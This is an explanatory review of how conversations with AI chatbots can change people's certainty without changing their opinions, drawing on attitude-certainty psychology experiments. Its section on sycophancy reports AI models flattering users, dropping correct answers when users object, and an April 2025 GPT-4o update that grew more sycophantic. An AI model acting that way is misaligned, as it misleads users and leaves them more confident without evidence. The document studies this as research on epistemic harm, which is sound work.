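# Measuring epistemic harm from AI conversations: changes in confidence, not only in opinion

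## Opinion, certainty and accuracy: three things a conversation can change

A conversation with an AI chatbot can change which side of a question a person takes, how confident the person feels, and how well that confidence fits the facts. Researchers who study the influence of chatbots have to decide which of these to measure, and the choice matters because any one can change without the others.

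A person who favours a charge on cars entering the city centre might rate their support at 6 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). After discussing the policy with a chatbot for twenty minutes, they mark 6 again, but their certainty has risen from 60 to 90 out of 100. A study that compares only the two opinion ratings would record no effect and miss the rise in certainty. Nobody could tell from these four numbers whether that rise was a good thing.

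### Stance, extremity, certainty and credence

Stance is which side of a question a person takes and how far towards that side they are. In this example, it is 6 out of 7. Attitude extremity is the distance between a stance and the neutral midpoint of 4, so 2 and 6 are equally extreme. Extremity can therefore stay the same when someone changes sides, as in a move from 3 to 5, and increase when they stay on the same side, as in a move from 5 to 7.

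Attitude certainty is how sure a person feels about an attitude, whatever its direction or extremity. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of the psychology of attitude certainty, describes it as a tag on an attitude that answers the question "Is my evaluation correct?" The review gives the example of two customers who turn down a salesperson. One could hardly think of a counterargument and leaves wondering whether the salesperson had a point. The other found the pitch easy to rebut and leaves surer than before. Both may rate the product equally badly, so a survey of ratings would not distinguish them. According to the review, this is why a message can have "previously hidden effects" even when it doesn't change an attitude's direction or extremity.

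People with more extreme opinions tend to be more certain of them, as Heinzelmann and Tran report in *Extremists are more confident*, but many exceptions make extremity an unreliable measure of certainty. Someone who has read a lot about congestion charges and thinks the costs and benefits roughly cancel may mark 4 with a certainty of 95, while a newcomer may mark 7 on a first impression with a certainty of only 30. A researcher can test knowledge of a topic with a quiz, but has to ask people how certain they are because, as *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* points out, there is no objective measure of certainty.

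Credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person gives to a claim being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident of some possibility and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. The claim must be one that could turn out true or false, such as "the charge will cut traffic in the centre by at least a tenth within a year". After a different chat, the person in the opening example might lower their credence in that claim from 80% to 50% but still mark 6 with a certainty of 60, because they mainly want the charge to raise money for buses.

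### Value judgments and factual claims

People use "confident" both for opinions ("I'm right to support the charge") and for predictions ("the charge will cut traffic"). Even on factual matters, the word has two uses. Heinzelmann and Tran imagine someone who gives a credence of 0.7 to the claim that Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia. That credence is about Georgia, but the person may also wonder whether 0.7 is the right number, rather than 0.6 or 0.8, and this doubt is about their own state of mind. Some philosophers use "confidence" for the first kind of sureness, while others, like most behavioural scientists, use it for the second. People who are asked "How confident are you?" in a questionnaire may therefore be answering different questions.

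Anyone can check that Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia. With enough claims of this sort, a researcher can test whether the claims a person is 70% confident in are true about 70% of the time. Psychologists call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration. It can't be measured this way for value judgments, because they have no answers that everyone accepts.

Philosophers disagree about what it is to be unsure of a moral judgment. *Moral Bayesianism*, a paper on degrees of moral belief, takes from the philosopher Michael Smith a distinction between certitude, which is how sure someone is that an act is wrong, and importance, which is how wrong they think it is. A person can be quite certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and only half convinced that eating meat is gravely wrong. This is close to the psychologists' distinction between certainty and extremity. If moral judgments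 are beliefs, certitude is the probability a person assigns to a moral claim. Non-cognitivists hold instead that a moral judgment expresses something more like a desire than a belief. Makins suggests in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* that, on this view, doubt could be a matter of having conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. A rise in certainty from 60 to 90 would then mean that the person had become less conflicted, not that they assigned the claim a higher probability.

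A researcher can leave that dispute open, because on either view nobody can mark the 90 right or wrong as they could a claim about Tbilisi. But most attitudes to policies have a large factual part, which can be marked. Support for the charge rests on beliefs about traffic, costs and what happened in cities that tried it. If a chat has made someone surer of the policy, a researcher can at least check whether it also made those beliefs more accurate.

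### When a change in confidence is a harm

Epistemic harm is a change that leaves a person's beliefs, or their confidence in them, less well matched to the truth or the evidence. Some writing on chatbots uses the term more narrowly. *AI Gossip* (2025), an essay on the things chatbots make up, gives the examples of users who come to believe something false and dangerous (that eating rocks is good for them) or who pick up a bias. Carey (2023), in *Misinformation and Epistemic Harm*, uses the term more broadly for anything that tends to lower the overall quality of a person's epistemic position, including a loss of confidence in a good belief. The opening example calls for the broader sense, because the chatbot may not have told that person anything false.

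Confidence can go up or down, and it can do so with good evidence or without it. That makes four cases:

- Confidence rises, and good evidence is the reason. General relativity implies that the Sun bends light passing near it, and in 1919 two expeditions observed the bending during an eclipse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the episode to show how credence ought to behave: physicists should have become more confident in the theory, and all the more so because the observation was surprising.
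- Confidence rises without good evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a puzzle in which a player has to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The player guesses "each number goes up by two". A chatbot then offers 8-10-12, which it has built to fit the guess. The player feels confirmed, but an example made to fit the guess says nothing about whether the guess is right.
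- Confidence falls, and good evidence is the reason. Someone is 90% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A chatbot tells them that it is Canberra and points them to an atlas. They are less sure than they were and better off for it.
- Confidence falls without good evidence. Simion (2023), in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, imagines a trusted village journalist who reports that scientists disagree about climate change and the safety of vaccines. The report is true, in that a few isolated dissenters exist. The villagers nevertheless begin to hesitate over expert claims that they had every reason to accept. A chatbot that attached the same sort of doubt to every settled question could do the same.

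A rise or fall in confidence is a harm only when it happens without evidence. When there is evidence, the person has responded sensibly to learning something. So a rise in confidence alone doesn't show harm. An evaluation that counted every rise as damage would classify good teaching as harmful, and one that counted every fall as healthy would classify the village journalist's case as a good outcome. The move from 60 to 90 in the opening example could be either kind of rise. The chatbot may have gone through the traffic figures from several cities, or it may have told the person how thoughtful their position was.

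"Without good evidence" is also a matter of degree, and for credences that degree can be expressed in numbers. On the Bayesian account, new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Raising a credence from 60% (odds of 3 to 2) to 90% (9 to 1) therefore requires evidence six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If a chat supplied evidence only twice as probable, the credence should rise to 75% (3 to 1), so for someone who ends at 90%, the evidence justifies only half of the increase. In real conversations the ratio isn't given, and people can reasonably disagree about it, so this works better as a standard to keep in mind than as something to compute from a transcript.

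Flattery might push someone from 60% to 90% confidence in a claim that happens to be true. Their confidence is then closer to the truth, but they have no more reason for it. Carey would still allow that this can be harmful, since the wider sense includes true beliefs that are defective in some other way. Good evidence can also lead someone to a false conclusion through bad luck. Both possibilities make it hard to judge one conversation about one claim. The difficulty matters less over many claims, because confidence that grows without evidence will grow on false claims as well as true ones, making the gap between confidence and accuracy visible.

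### Chatbots, sycophancy and training on approval

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what text comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a model of this kind to answer a user's messages, producing each reply piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such a model distinguishes only more likely continuations from less likely ones, not true ones from false ones. That is a fair description of a model trained only to predict text, but it fits chatbots less well because developers train their models further, partly by rewarding correct answers.

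OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training steps. The company starts with the predictor, or base model, and trains it on examples of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether the response is correct, safe and liked by users.

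Sycophancy can arise when replies are judged by whether users like them. It is an AI model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Batista and Griffiths distinguish it from hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, whereas sycophancy selects what the user sees so that it reinforces what they already believe. A reply that lists five sound arguments for the congestion charge and leaves out the five against it may contain no errors. Some technical work uses a stricter definition. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a user's false belief, though they acknowledge that others include unearned praise and emotional validation. The stricter definition makes sycophancy easier to measure, but it would exclude a one-sided reply about a policy, where the user's view is neither true nor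 false.

Shapira and colleagues also show how a modest preference for agreement among human raters can become a strong tendency to agree in the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (the "RLHF" in their title), raters pick which of two answers they prefer. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters will choose one over the other. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

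An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a user has said something false and there are only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects. The base model gives each half the time. Raters pick the agreeable reply 60 times in 100, odds of 3 to 2. In the standard version of the mathematics, training at strength 1 multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5, so it agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters. Training at strength 5 multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, so the model agrees 88% of the time, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

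If raters prefer the correction, the same arithmetic makes the model agree with false claims less often. At least when training changes the model only slightly, the direction of the effect depends on whether agreement with false claims earns a higher average score than correction does. If the base model hardly ever agrees with the false claim, the effect is almost zero, because training multiplies a rate that is already tiny.

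Something like this seems to have happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model it then ran on, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI released the changes together, we can't tell from this episode how much effect the clicks had on their own.

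Training on approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested models at successive stages of training and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model favoured an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and did so more strongly for a professor than for an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every model with later training. These were fairly small open models answering multiple-choice questions, and the largest commercial systems may differ. If the pattern holds for them, removing user approval from the ratings entirely would still leave a model somewhat inclined to go along with what it has just read.

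## Psychology experiments on what makes people certain of an attitude

If chatbots tend to agree with their users, it matters whether agreement makes people more certain and what else has that effect. Social psychologists were testing this long before chatbots existed, by changing one feature of a situation, such as how many other people seem to agree, and then asking participants how sure they are. Several features that raise certainty give people little or no information about whether they are right.

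### How researchers measure certainty

The simplest measure is a single question about how certain someone is of their attitude, answered on a scale from 1 to 9. Many studies ask several questions and average the answers. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), from psychologists at Iowa State University, used seven questions. Four measure how certain people are that they know what their "true attitude on this topic really is", and three measure how certain they are that it is the right one, for instance "the correct attitude to have".

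The two groups of questions go back to *Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007), which divided certainty into clarity (being sure what one's attitude is) and correctness (being sure it is the right one to hold). A single question about certainty can't show whether the supporter of the congestion charge whose certainty went from 60 to 90 has worked out what they think or has become convinced that they are right and that everyone else should agree.

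Petrocelli and colleagues ran four experiments to show that clarity and correctness are distinct. The first supported this distinction using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. In the second, participants who stated their attitude repeatedly became clearer about it. In the third, news that other people agreed with them affected their sense of being correct. The fourth found that clarity and correctness each made people harder to persuade.

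Other researchers have since studied what else affects clarity. In the first study in *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), 190 undergraduates read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then gave some students a fake score of 9 out of 10 for how far those thoughts came from their important values, others a fake score of 2, and a control group no score. Average clarity was 6.36 in the group that scored 9, 5.57 in the group that scored 2 and 5.59 in the control group. For correctness the averages were 5.57, 5.18 and 4.92, and these differences were not statistically significant. The article concludes that the feedback raised clarity but not correctness. That seems too strong, because the group that scored 9 was higher than the control group by similar amounts on both measures, 0.77 for clarity and 0.65 for correctness.

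The article also cites Itzchakov and colleagues (2018), who found that having a listener while sharing an opinion makes people clearer about it but no surer that it is correct. If chatbots work as listeners in this way, users might rate their general certainty higher after a chat simply because they have put their view into words. This would be fairly harmless, so a study of chatbots has good reason to ask about clarity and correctness separately. Most of the experiments below asked only about certainty in general.

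### The six appraisals

People can't look up whether an attitude is correct. According to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, they infer how certain to be from what they think of its basis. When the basis impresses them, they become more certain, and when it disappoints them, they become less so. If it does neither, or if they never stop to consider it, their certainty stays where it was. The review calls these judgments appraisals and lists six:

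- Accuracy: whether the information behind the attitude is true.
- Completeness: whether there is enough of it, and whether one has given it enough thought.
- Relevance: whether it bears on the question. A BMW parked outside a house says nothing about whether to buy the house.
- Legitimacy: whether it is fair to use. A judge may tell jurors to disregard a statement that is both true and relevant.
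- Importance: whether it carries much weight. Zakay (1985) asked people which of two patients they would help first. They were more certain of their choice when it rested on the patients' general health, which people considered the most important factor, than when it rested on age or mental state.
- Affective validation: whether the attitude feels right when one thinks about it or uses it.

This list mostly organises experiments that psychologists had already done. Many of them did not measure which appraisal was at work, so the review matched those experiments to appraisals by educated guesses. The review also acknowledges that there is less research on relevance, legitimacy and importance than on the other appraisals.

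The most important point for chatbots is that all six appraisals are impressions, so an experimenter or a chatbot can change someone's impression of the evidence without changing the evidence. The review doesn't address when the resulting certainty is too high, because overconfidence is hard to define for likes and dislikes. The experiments therefore show what makes people more certain, but only occasionally show whether that certainty is justified.

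### Six things that raise certainty

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so everything said here about how a chatbot could produce the same effect is a hypothesis.

*Attitudes*, a handbook chapter that reviews the field (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), describes how Petrocelli and colleagues tested whether agreement from others makes people more certain of an attitude. Undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy. Whatever they answered, the experimenters told some of them that most other students shared their view and told the rest that very few did. The students who thought they were in the majority were more certain of their opinion, and in particular more certain that it was correct.

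Becoming more certain is a reasonable response to real agreement, since many people who reach the same conclusion separately are less likely to all be wrong. The students could not have known that the experimenters had made up the figures. A chatbot's agreement might have the same effect as another person's, or a larger one if the user regards it as an expert, because people are also more certain of attitudes they get from expert sources. But if the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with the opposite opinion, its agreement is not evidence that the user is right.

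Expressing an attitude repeatedly can make people more certain of it. Holland and colleagues (2003) had participants report their attitudes to two issues either once or six times, on six different scales. After six reports, the attitudes came to mind faster and people were more certain of them, though they had learned nothing new about the issues. Later work, as Tormala and Rucker explain, traced this effect mostly to clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is. Repetition can also make the attitudes themselves more extreme. In a long chat, a user may restate their view in message after message while the chatbot paraphrases it back, which could have the same effects.

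How easily people can think of reasons for an attitude may affect how certain they are of it. Haddock and colleagues (1999) asked people for either three or seven arguments in favour of their own position on doctor-assisted suicide. Among people whose views were initially moderate, those who produced three arguments were more certain afterwards than those who produced seven. People apparently took the difficulty of finding the last few arguments as a sign that their case was weak, even though seven arguments should support a position better than three.

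In an experiment by Norwick and Epley (2003), described in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, people were more certain that a statement was true when it was easy to read. But Tsai and McGill (2011) found that ease lowered consumers' confidence in a choice when they thought about it abstractly, apparently because they associated effort with more desirable results. A chatbot that writes five fluent arguments for the user's side in a few seconds might make that side feel easy to defend, unless the user attributes the ease to the chatbot.

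**Perceived thoroughness of thought.** Barden and Petty (2008) had participants list their thoughts about an issue, then told them they had listed more or fewer thoughts than most people. Those told "more" believed they had considered the issue more carefully and were more certain of their attitudes. Wan and colleagues (2010) showed a toothpaste advertisement to people who were mentally tired and people who weren't. The tired people thought they had read it more thoroughly and were more certain of their opinion of the toothpaste, perhaps because reading it had felt like hard work.

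Tormala, Clarkson and Henderson (2011) told participants, whether or not it was true, that they had taken more or less time than others to form an opinion. People who believed in careful deliberation were more certain if they thought they had been slow, while people who believed in gut reactions were more certain if they thought they had been quick. Talking with a chatbot for twenty minutes, or being complimented by it on how deeply they have thought about something, might similarly give users the impression that they have been thorough.

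**Direct experience.** Wu and Shaffer (1987) asked people to choose between two peanut butters. Some tasted them, and others could only inspect the packaging. The tasters were more confident in their preference. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* attributes this to accuracy, on the grounds that people trust their own experience more than second-hand reports, but it allows that taste may simply matter more than packaging when choosing peanut butter. Direct experience is probably the hardest of the six for a chatbot to supply, though it could prompt users to recall their own experiences, such as sitting in traffic in the city centre, and to give them more weight.

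Rucker and colleagues (2008) showed people a message promoting a mountain bike. Some versions suggested that the source had considered both positive and negative reactions to the bike, and others did not. People who saw the "both sides" version were more certain of their attitudes, and the researchers could explain the difference by how complete the information seemed. The effect appeared only in people with a high need for cognition, meaning they tend to enjoy thinking.

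Actually seeing both sides can make people less certain. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2008), people who received a mixture of good and bad information about a department store were less certain of their attitudes than people who received only good or only bad information. The two results suggest that people may be most certain when they believe somebody has considered the other side but see little of it themselves. No single experiment here tested that combination. A chatbot might produce it by promising to weigh the pros and cons, mentioning a couple of mild objections and then siding with the user.

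### More information without more accuracy

The experiments on thoroughness and on hearing both sides both suggest that people use a feeling of completeness to judge how sure to be. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* cites a study by Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), which found that people grew more confident as they received more information, even when the extra information did not make them more accurate. Chatbots produce a lot of text, so they could plausibly make users more confident without improving their judgment. Tormala and Rucker also cite research by Fisher and colleagues (2015), who found that access to the internet makes people feel more knowledgeable, regardless of what they actually know.

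The same feeling can also make people less certain. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) prompted some participants to think about features of a bicycle, then gave everyone a description that left out one of those features. The participants who had been thinking about the missing feature were less certain of their attitudes. Koehler (1994) found that people asked to come up with several possible answers to a question, such as what someone's job might be, were less confident than people asked for only one. A chatbot could mention what it has left out or offer a second explanation in a sentence or two. Another hypothesis is that users would respond like the participants in these experiments.

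### Resisting an argument

Tormala and Petty showed in experiments published in 2002 that even an argument against someone's attitude can make them more certain of it.

Researchers told undergraduates that their university might introduce comprehensive final-year exams that students would have to pass to graduate, a policy they could be expected to dislike. The students read a message in favour of the exams, knowing that they would have to list counterarguments. The message argued that grades would improve, that graduates would earn higher starting salaries, that the university would join a national trend and that students could compare their scores with those at other universities.

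Every student who read the message saw the same arguments. The researchers told one group that these were the strongest arguments the university could make. They told another group that the arguments were weak and that they were collecting reactions to all kinds of points. A control group heard about the possible policy, read an unrelated article and was not asked to think of counterarguments. All the students then rated their attitude to the exams and how certain they were of it. In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the procedure and also asked students how they would vote on the policy.

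| Average rating | Control group | Message described as weak | Message described as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: attitude | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| First experiment: certainty | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Second experiment: attitude | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Second experiment: certainty | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |

The differences in attitude were not statistically significant, so by the usual standard the message persuaded neither group. But the students who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain than the control group, by a little over half a standard deviation in the first experiment and a little over a third in the second. Those who thought the arguments were weak did not differ reliably from the control group in certainty. They scored 0.77 lower in the first experiment, which was not statistically significant, and almost the same in the second.

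Tormala and Petty explain this as an inference. A student who has just resisted the strongest arguments for the exams may reason that those arguments would have changed their attitude if it were wrong. Resisting weak arguments gives them much less reason to be certain, because they could have done so even if their attitude were wrong.

Two checks support this explanation. The groups' counterarguments did not differ in number, quality or focus, so the "strong" group hadn't simply argued better. In a separate experiment, certainty rose only when the researchers led students to believe they had resisted the message. The extra certainty also made students harder to persuade with a second message and brought their voting intentions closer to their attitudes.

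A failed attempt at persuasion can therefore make people more or less certain of an attitude without changing the attitude itself. In a later experiment, Tormala and Petty used the exam message again and gave students fake computer-generated grades for their counterarguments. Attitudes didn't change. Students told that their counterarguments were strong remained about as certain as before, at around 7 out of 9, while students told that theirs were weak became less certain.

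Rucker and Petty (2004) found that people who tried to resist a very persuasive message by looking for faults, but found hardly any, became more certain of their new attitude than people whose attitude had changed just as much without looking for faults.

The students in the 2002 experiments had little besides a label to tell them the arguments were strong, yet resisting those arguments made them more certain of their own view. A user who asks a chatbot for "the strongest arguments against my view" supplies that label themselves, and may become more certain if the reply doesn't change their mind, however good or bad the arguments were. Sycophancy could add to this. If a chatbot raises an objection and then gives way as soon as the user pushes back, the user might feel that they have won an argument against a well-informed opponent. Both are hypotheses, and the second seems especially worth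 testing because the user's sense of victory would come from the chatbot's training and might have nothing to do with the quality of their argument.

### How well the findings hold up

The strong and weak labels have worked in more recent experiments, with some limits. In the first of two experiments in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, 241 students who supported drug testing for welfare recipients read three arguments against it, which the researchers described as either the strongest or the weakest available. After the students wrote down their thoughts, a computer told some that they had refuted the message very well and others that they had given a great deal of support to their own opinion.

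The label affected certainty only among students who believed they had refuted the message. Their average certainty was 7.0 after "strong" arguments and 6.12 after "weak" ones. Among students who believed they had supported their own side, the averages were 6.53 and 6.66. A second experiment, with 287 students, found the same pattern using a proposal that students either work for their university while enrolled or pay out-of-state tuition. The averages were 6.93 and 6.38 among the refuters, and 6.58 and 6.62 among the supporters. The article reports a standardised difference of 0.53 among the refuters in both experiments, but its averages and standard deviations for the second give about 0.34.

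Every group in these experiments received a message, so the results can't show whether rebutting a strong argument raised certainty or rebutting a weak one lowered it. They do suggest that the effect depends on people feeling they have answered the other side. A chatbot that only helps users elaborate their own case may not produce this effect, though it could still make them more certain if arguments come to mind easily or they feel they have thought the issue through.

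Tormala and Rucker's 2025 chapter describes complications that are mostly exceptions and reversals, not failed replications. For example, students who rejected a message from a minority of their fellow students lost certainty if they believed they had rejected it because of its source and considered that reason illegitimate. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* covers work by Rydell and colleagues (2006), who told some participants that people who resist persuasion are unintelligent. For those participants, resisting a strong message no longer increased certainty.

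Tormala and Rucker, who wrote the handbook chapter, helped develop the appraisal framework and ran many of the experiments it explains, so the chapter isn't an independent assessment. Much of this research used undergraduates and false feedback, and often unfamiliar or invented policies. The students in Tormala and Petty's experiments reported their certainty in the same session, so their answers don't show whether a rise in certainty lasts for a week.

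The results may also depend on how hard people are thinking. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* predicts that appraisals matter mainly when people have the motivation and ability to think about an issue. For instance, the effect of resisting a strong message is more likely in people who enjoy thinking or have nothing else on their minds. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question may not reflect on the basis of their attitude at all, so the experiments probably apply best to people who set out to discuss something they care about.

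## Psychology experiments on what certainty does: resistance to persuasion and behaviour

Becoming surer of an attitude matters in practice if it makes people treat later arguments differently, keep the attitude for longer or act on it more. Psychologists use the term "attitude strength" for how durable an attitude is and how much impact it has. Certainty is one of several features that predict attitude strength, as are the attitude's importance to the person and how easily it comes to mind.

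Tormala and Rucker write that the traditional view, that more certain attitudes are stronger, is widely supported but needs updating. Much of the support comes from studies that measured how certain people already were. These studies can't show that certainty made the attitudes stronger, because the influence may run the other way. For example, someone may be certain of an answer because they have given it for years.

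### Certainty and behaviour

People don't always act on the attitudes they report. In 1934 LaPiere compared what hotel and restaurant owners in the United States said about serving a young Chinese couple with what happened when such a couple arrived. The owners' stated attitudes were much more negative than their behaviour. Findings like this led some psychologists to question whether attitudes were worth studying, and others to investigate when attitudes do guide behaviour.

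Fazio and Zanna (1978) proposed in *On the predictive validity of attitudes* that confidence is one of the conditions under which attitudes better predict behaviour. Earlier work had found that people act more consistently with an attitude when they have direct experience of its object than when they have only heard about it. In Fazio and Zanna's first experiment, people with direct experience were also more confident of their attitudes, as measured by asking how confident they were in each rating they had just made. This fits the idea that direct experience makes people act more consistently with their attitudes by making them more confident. But direct experience also makes attitudes easier to recall and gives people more relevant information, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of confidence.

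Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means attitudes predict behaviour perfectly. The correlation was higher for attitudes that people held with more certainty. Kraus reports an average effect of q = 0.39 across certainty and four other features, where q is the difference between two correlations after a standard transformation. This is about the difference between a correlation of 0.20 and one of 0.53. That would be a large effect, but it is an average over five features, and most people have a long history with the things they hold attitudes about.

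To remove that history, *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) included only studies in which people formed an attitude to something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a proposed university policy, and then had a chance to act on it. Across 29 research reports, covering 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants, the overall correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.52.

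Their evidence on confidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. They split the twelve studies that had measured confidence into a less confident half and a more confident half. The correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.52 in the less confident half and 0.59 in the more confident half. The difference was small (q of about 0.10) and not statistically significant, although comparing whole studies probably understates the effect, since groups differ less in confidence than individuals do. When they compared conditions within the same report, more confident conditions tended to have higher attitude-behaviour correlations (r = 0.44). This result was significant, but a second method that calculated each effect more precisely did not confirm it.

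Glasman and Albarracín also tested why confidence might strengthen the link between attitudes and behaviour. They reasoned that people who doubt an attitude are likely to reconsider it when they have to act, using whatever information is at hand, while confident people keep the attitude they had. In their statistical model, confidence was associated with more stable attitudes, and stable attitudes predicted behaviour better, which fitted this account. One-sided information had a clearer effect than confidence. The correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.55 when people had received one-sided information and 0.43 when they hadn't, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the studies. Most participants were students in laboratories, and the studies all measured behaviour within about two weeks.

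Certainty can also predict what people intend to do without predicting what they do. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, describe research from 2003 that separated certainty about a policy from the importance people attached to it. Certainty and importance each predicted whether people said they would vote in a coming election, but only importance predicted whether they voted. More certain people were, however, less willing to find any candidate but their own acceptable, and people who were both certain and thought the issue important were especially likely to write to officials or attend public meetings.

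### Changing certainty without changing the attitude

To test whether certainty causes these effects, researchers have to change it without changing the attitude itself. They can give everyone the same information but attribute it to an expert for some people and to an unreliable source for others. They can also give false feedback, for instance about how many people agree, or use an unrelated task to make people feel confident or doubtful. They then check that the groups differ in certainty but hold equally favourable attitudes, so that a difference in attitude can't explain any later difference in behaviour.

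Rucker and Dubois used the first method in an experiment they presented at the same symposium as Tormala and Clarkson (2009), in *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty*. Participants read a message about a hotel from a source that left them either more or less certain of their opinion. The two groups liked the hotel equally, but the more certain group reported a stronger intention to buy.

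Manipulating certainty can change something else as well. Bizer and colleagues (2006) had some participants form an impression of a person while reading statements about that person. Others judged the statements on an unrelated dimension, so they had to form their impression later from memory. The first group was more certain, and their attitudes predicted their intentions better. But their attitudes also came to mind faster, which could explain why they were better predictors. This kind of problem is central to a dispute about whether certainty makes people harder to persuade.

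### Does certainty cause resistance?

DeAngelis (2012), in *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, checked the sources usually cited for the claim that certainty increases resistance to persuasion and found that several had not tested it. One was about whether false information about a pupil affected how people graded homework, one about conformity in small groups, and one about how the framing of a question changes the answer. These studies measured confidence in some judgment but did not examine whether people who were certain of an attitude resisted a message against it. The criticism still applies to some extent, because Tormala and Rucker's 2025 chapter cites the first two studies, among others, for the same claim.

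DeAngelis found one experiment that had tested the claim, the fourth by Petrocelli and colleagues, and identified a flaw in it. The researchers had raised or lowered students' certainty by telling them that most or few others shared their view. Students who thought they were in the majority would have taken the opposing message that followed for a minority opinion, while the others may have taken it for the majority's. Other research has found that messages with majority support tend to be more persuasive, so the less certain students may have changed their minds because the message seemed more popular.

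Her own experiment avoided this by trying to raise certainty through thinking. She asked 199 students either to spend seven minutes writing about a possible rise in tuition fees or to write about something else. A week or more later, 160 returned, and about half read an argument for raising fees.

The thinking task did not make students more certain. Those who did it had an average certainty of 5.09 out of 7, compared with 5.26 for those who wrote about something else. DeAngelis suggests that the students who did the task may have thought of points on both sides, which seems likely because the instructions asked them to list all the pros and cons they could think of.

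She could still test whether students who were more certain to begin with were harder to persuade. The message moved attitudes by 0.58 points on average, compared with 0.04 among students who didn't read it, but students who were more certain moved about as much as those who were less certain. Certainty did predict whether students' ratings changed at all, in either direction. Each extra point of certainty roughly halved the odds of a change. For example, odds of 4 to 1 would fall to about 2 to 1, lowering the probability of a change from 80% to 67%.

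This link was about as strong among students who hadn't read the message, so it is evidence that attitudes held with certainty are more stable, but not that they resist persuasion. Even the evidence for stability is uncertain, because the analysis did not account for where students had started. Most students strongly opposed higher fees, and those who opposed them most were the most certain. Someone who chooses the lowest option on every question can move in only one direction, so the most certain students may have changed less for that reason.

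One experiment with fewer than 150 students in its main analysis can't rule out a modest effect of certainty on resistance. Tormala and Petty's experiments also provide evidence that DeAngelis didn't count. Students who thought they had resisted strong arguments were harder to persuade with a second message, and the procedure did not make one group's view seem more popular. However, those students may have gained confidence in their ability to argue as well as in their attitude.

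In older work on "inoculation", McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) found that people who had dealt with arguments against a belief were better at resisting an attack on it two days later than people who had listed reasons in its favour. They did not attribute this to certainty, so their result is compatible with the claim that certainty makes beliefs more resistant to persuasion, but does not test it.

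In the most direct tests, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*) found that certainty increased resistance to persuasion for some attitudes and reduced it for others.

### Certainty as an amplifier

The effect of certainty depended on whether people were ambivalent, meaning they had both positive and negative reactions to the same thing. Clarkson and colleagues compared the "crystallization" hypothesis, that certainty makes any attitude harder to change, with their own "amplification" hypothesis, that certainty increases whatever effect the attitude already tends to have. If amplification is right, certainty should make one-sided attitudes, which tend to resist persuasion, more resistant, and ambivalent attitudes, which tend to give way, easier to change.

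In the first of the three experiments that Tormala and Clarkson summarise, some participants read one-sided information about a person, and others read a mixture of good and bad. Within each group, the source had either high or low credibility. The mixture made people more ambivalent, and the credible source made them more certain. Later in the session, everyone read a persuasive message about the same person. People who were more certain changed their attitudes less if those attitudes were one-sided, but more if they were ambivalent.

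The second experiment used reviews of a new department store and found the same reversal. The third used the store again but raised or lowered certainty with a task that prompted feelings of confidence or doubt. This avoided relying on a credible source, which could affect more than certainty, for instance by making people take the bad reviews more seriously. Participants then said how likely they were to shop at the store. Greater certainty made their intentions match their attitudes more closely when those attitudes were one-sided, but less closely when they were ambivalent.

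One possible reading of the result for ambivalent people is that someone who is quite sure a question has strong points on both sides has good reason to listen to a new argument. Someone who isn't sure what they think of the evidence so far may have less reason to.

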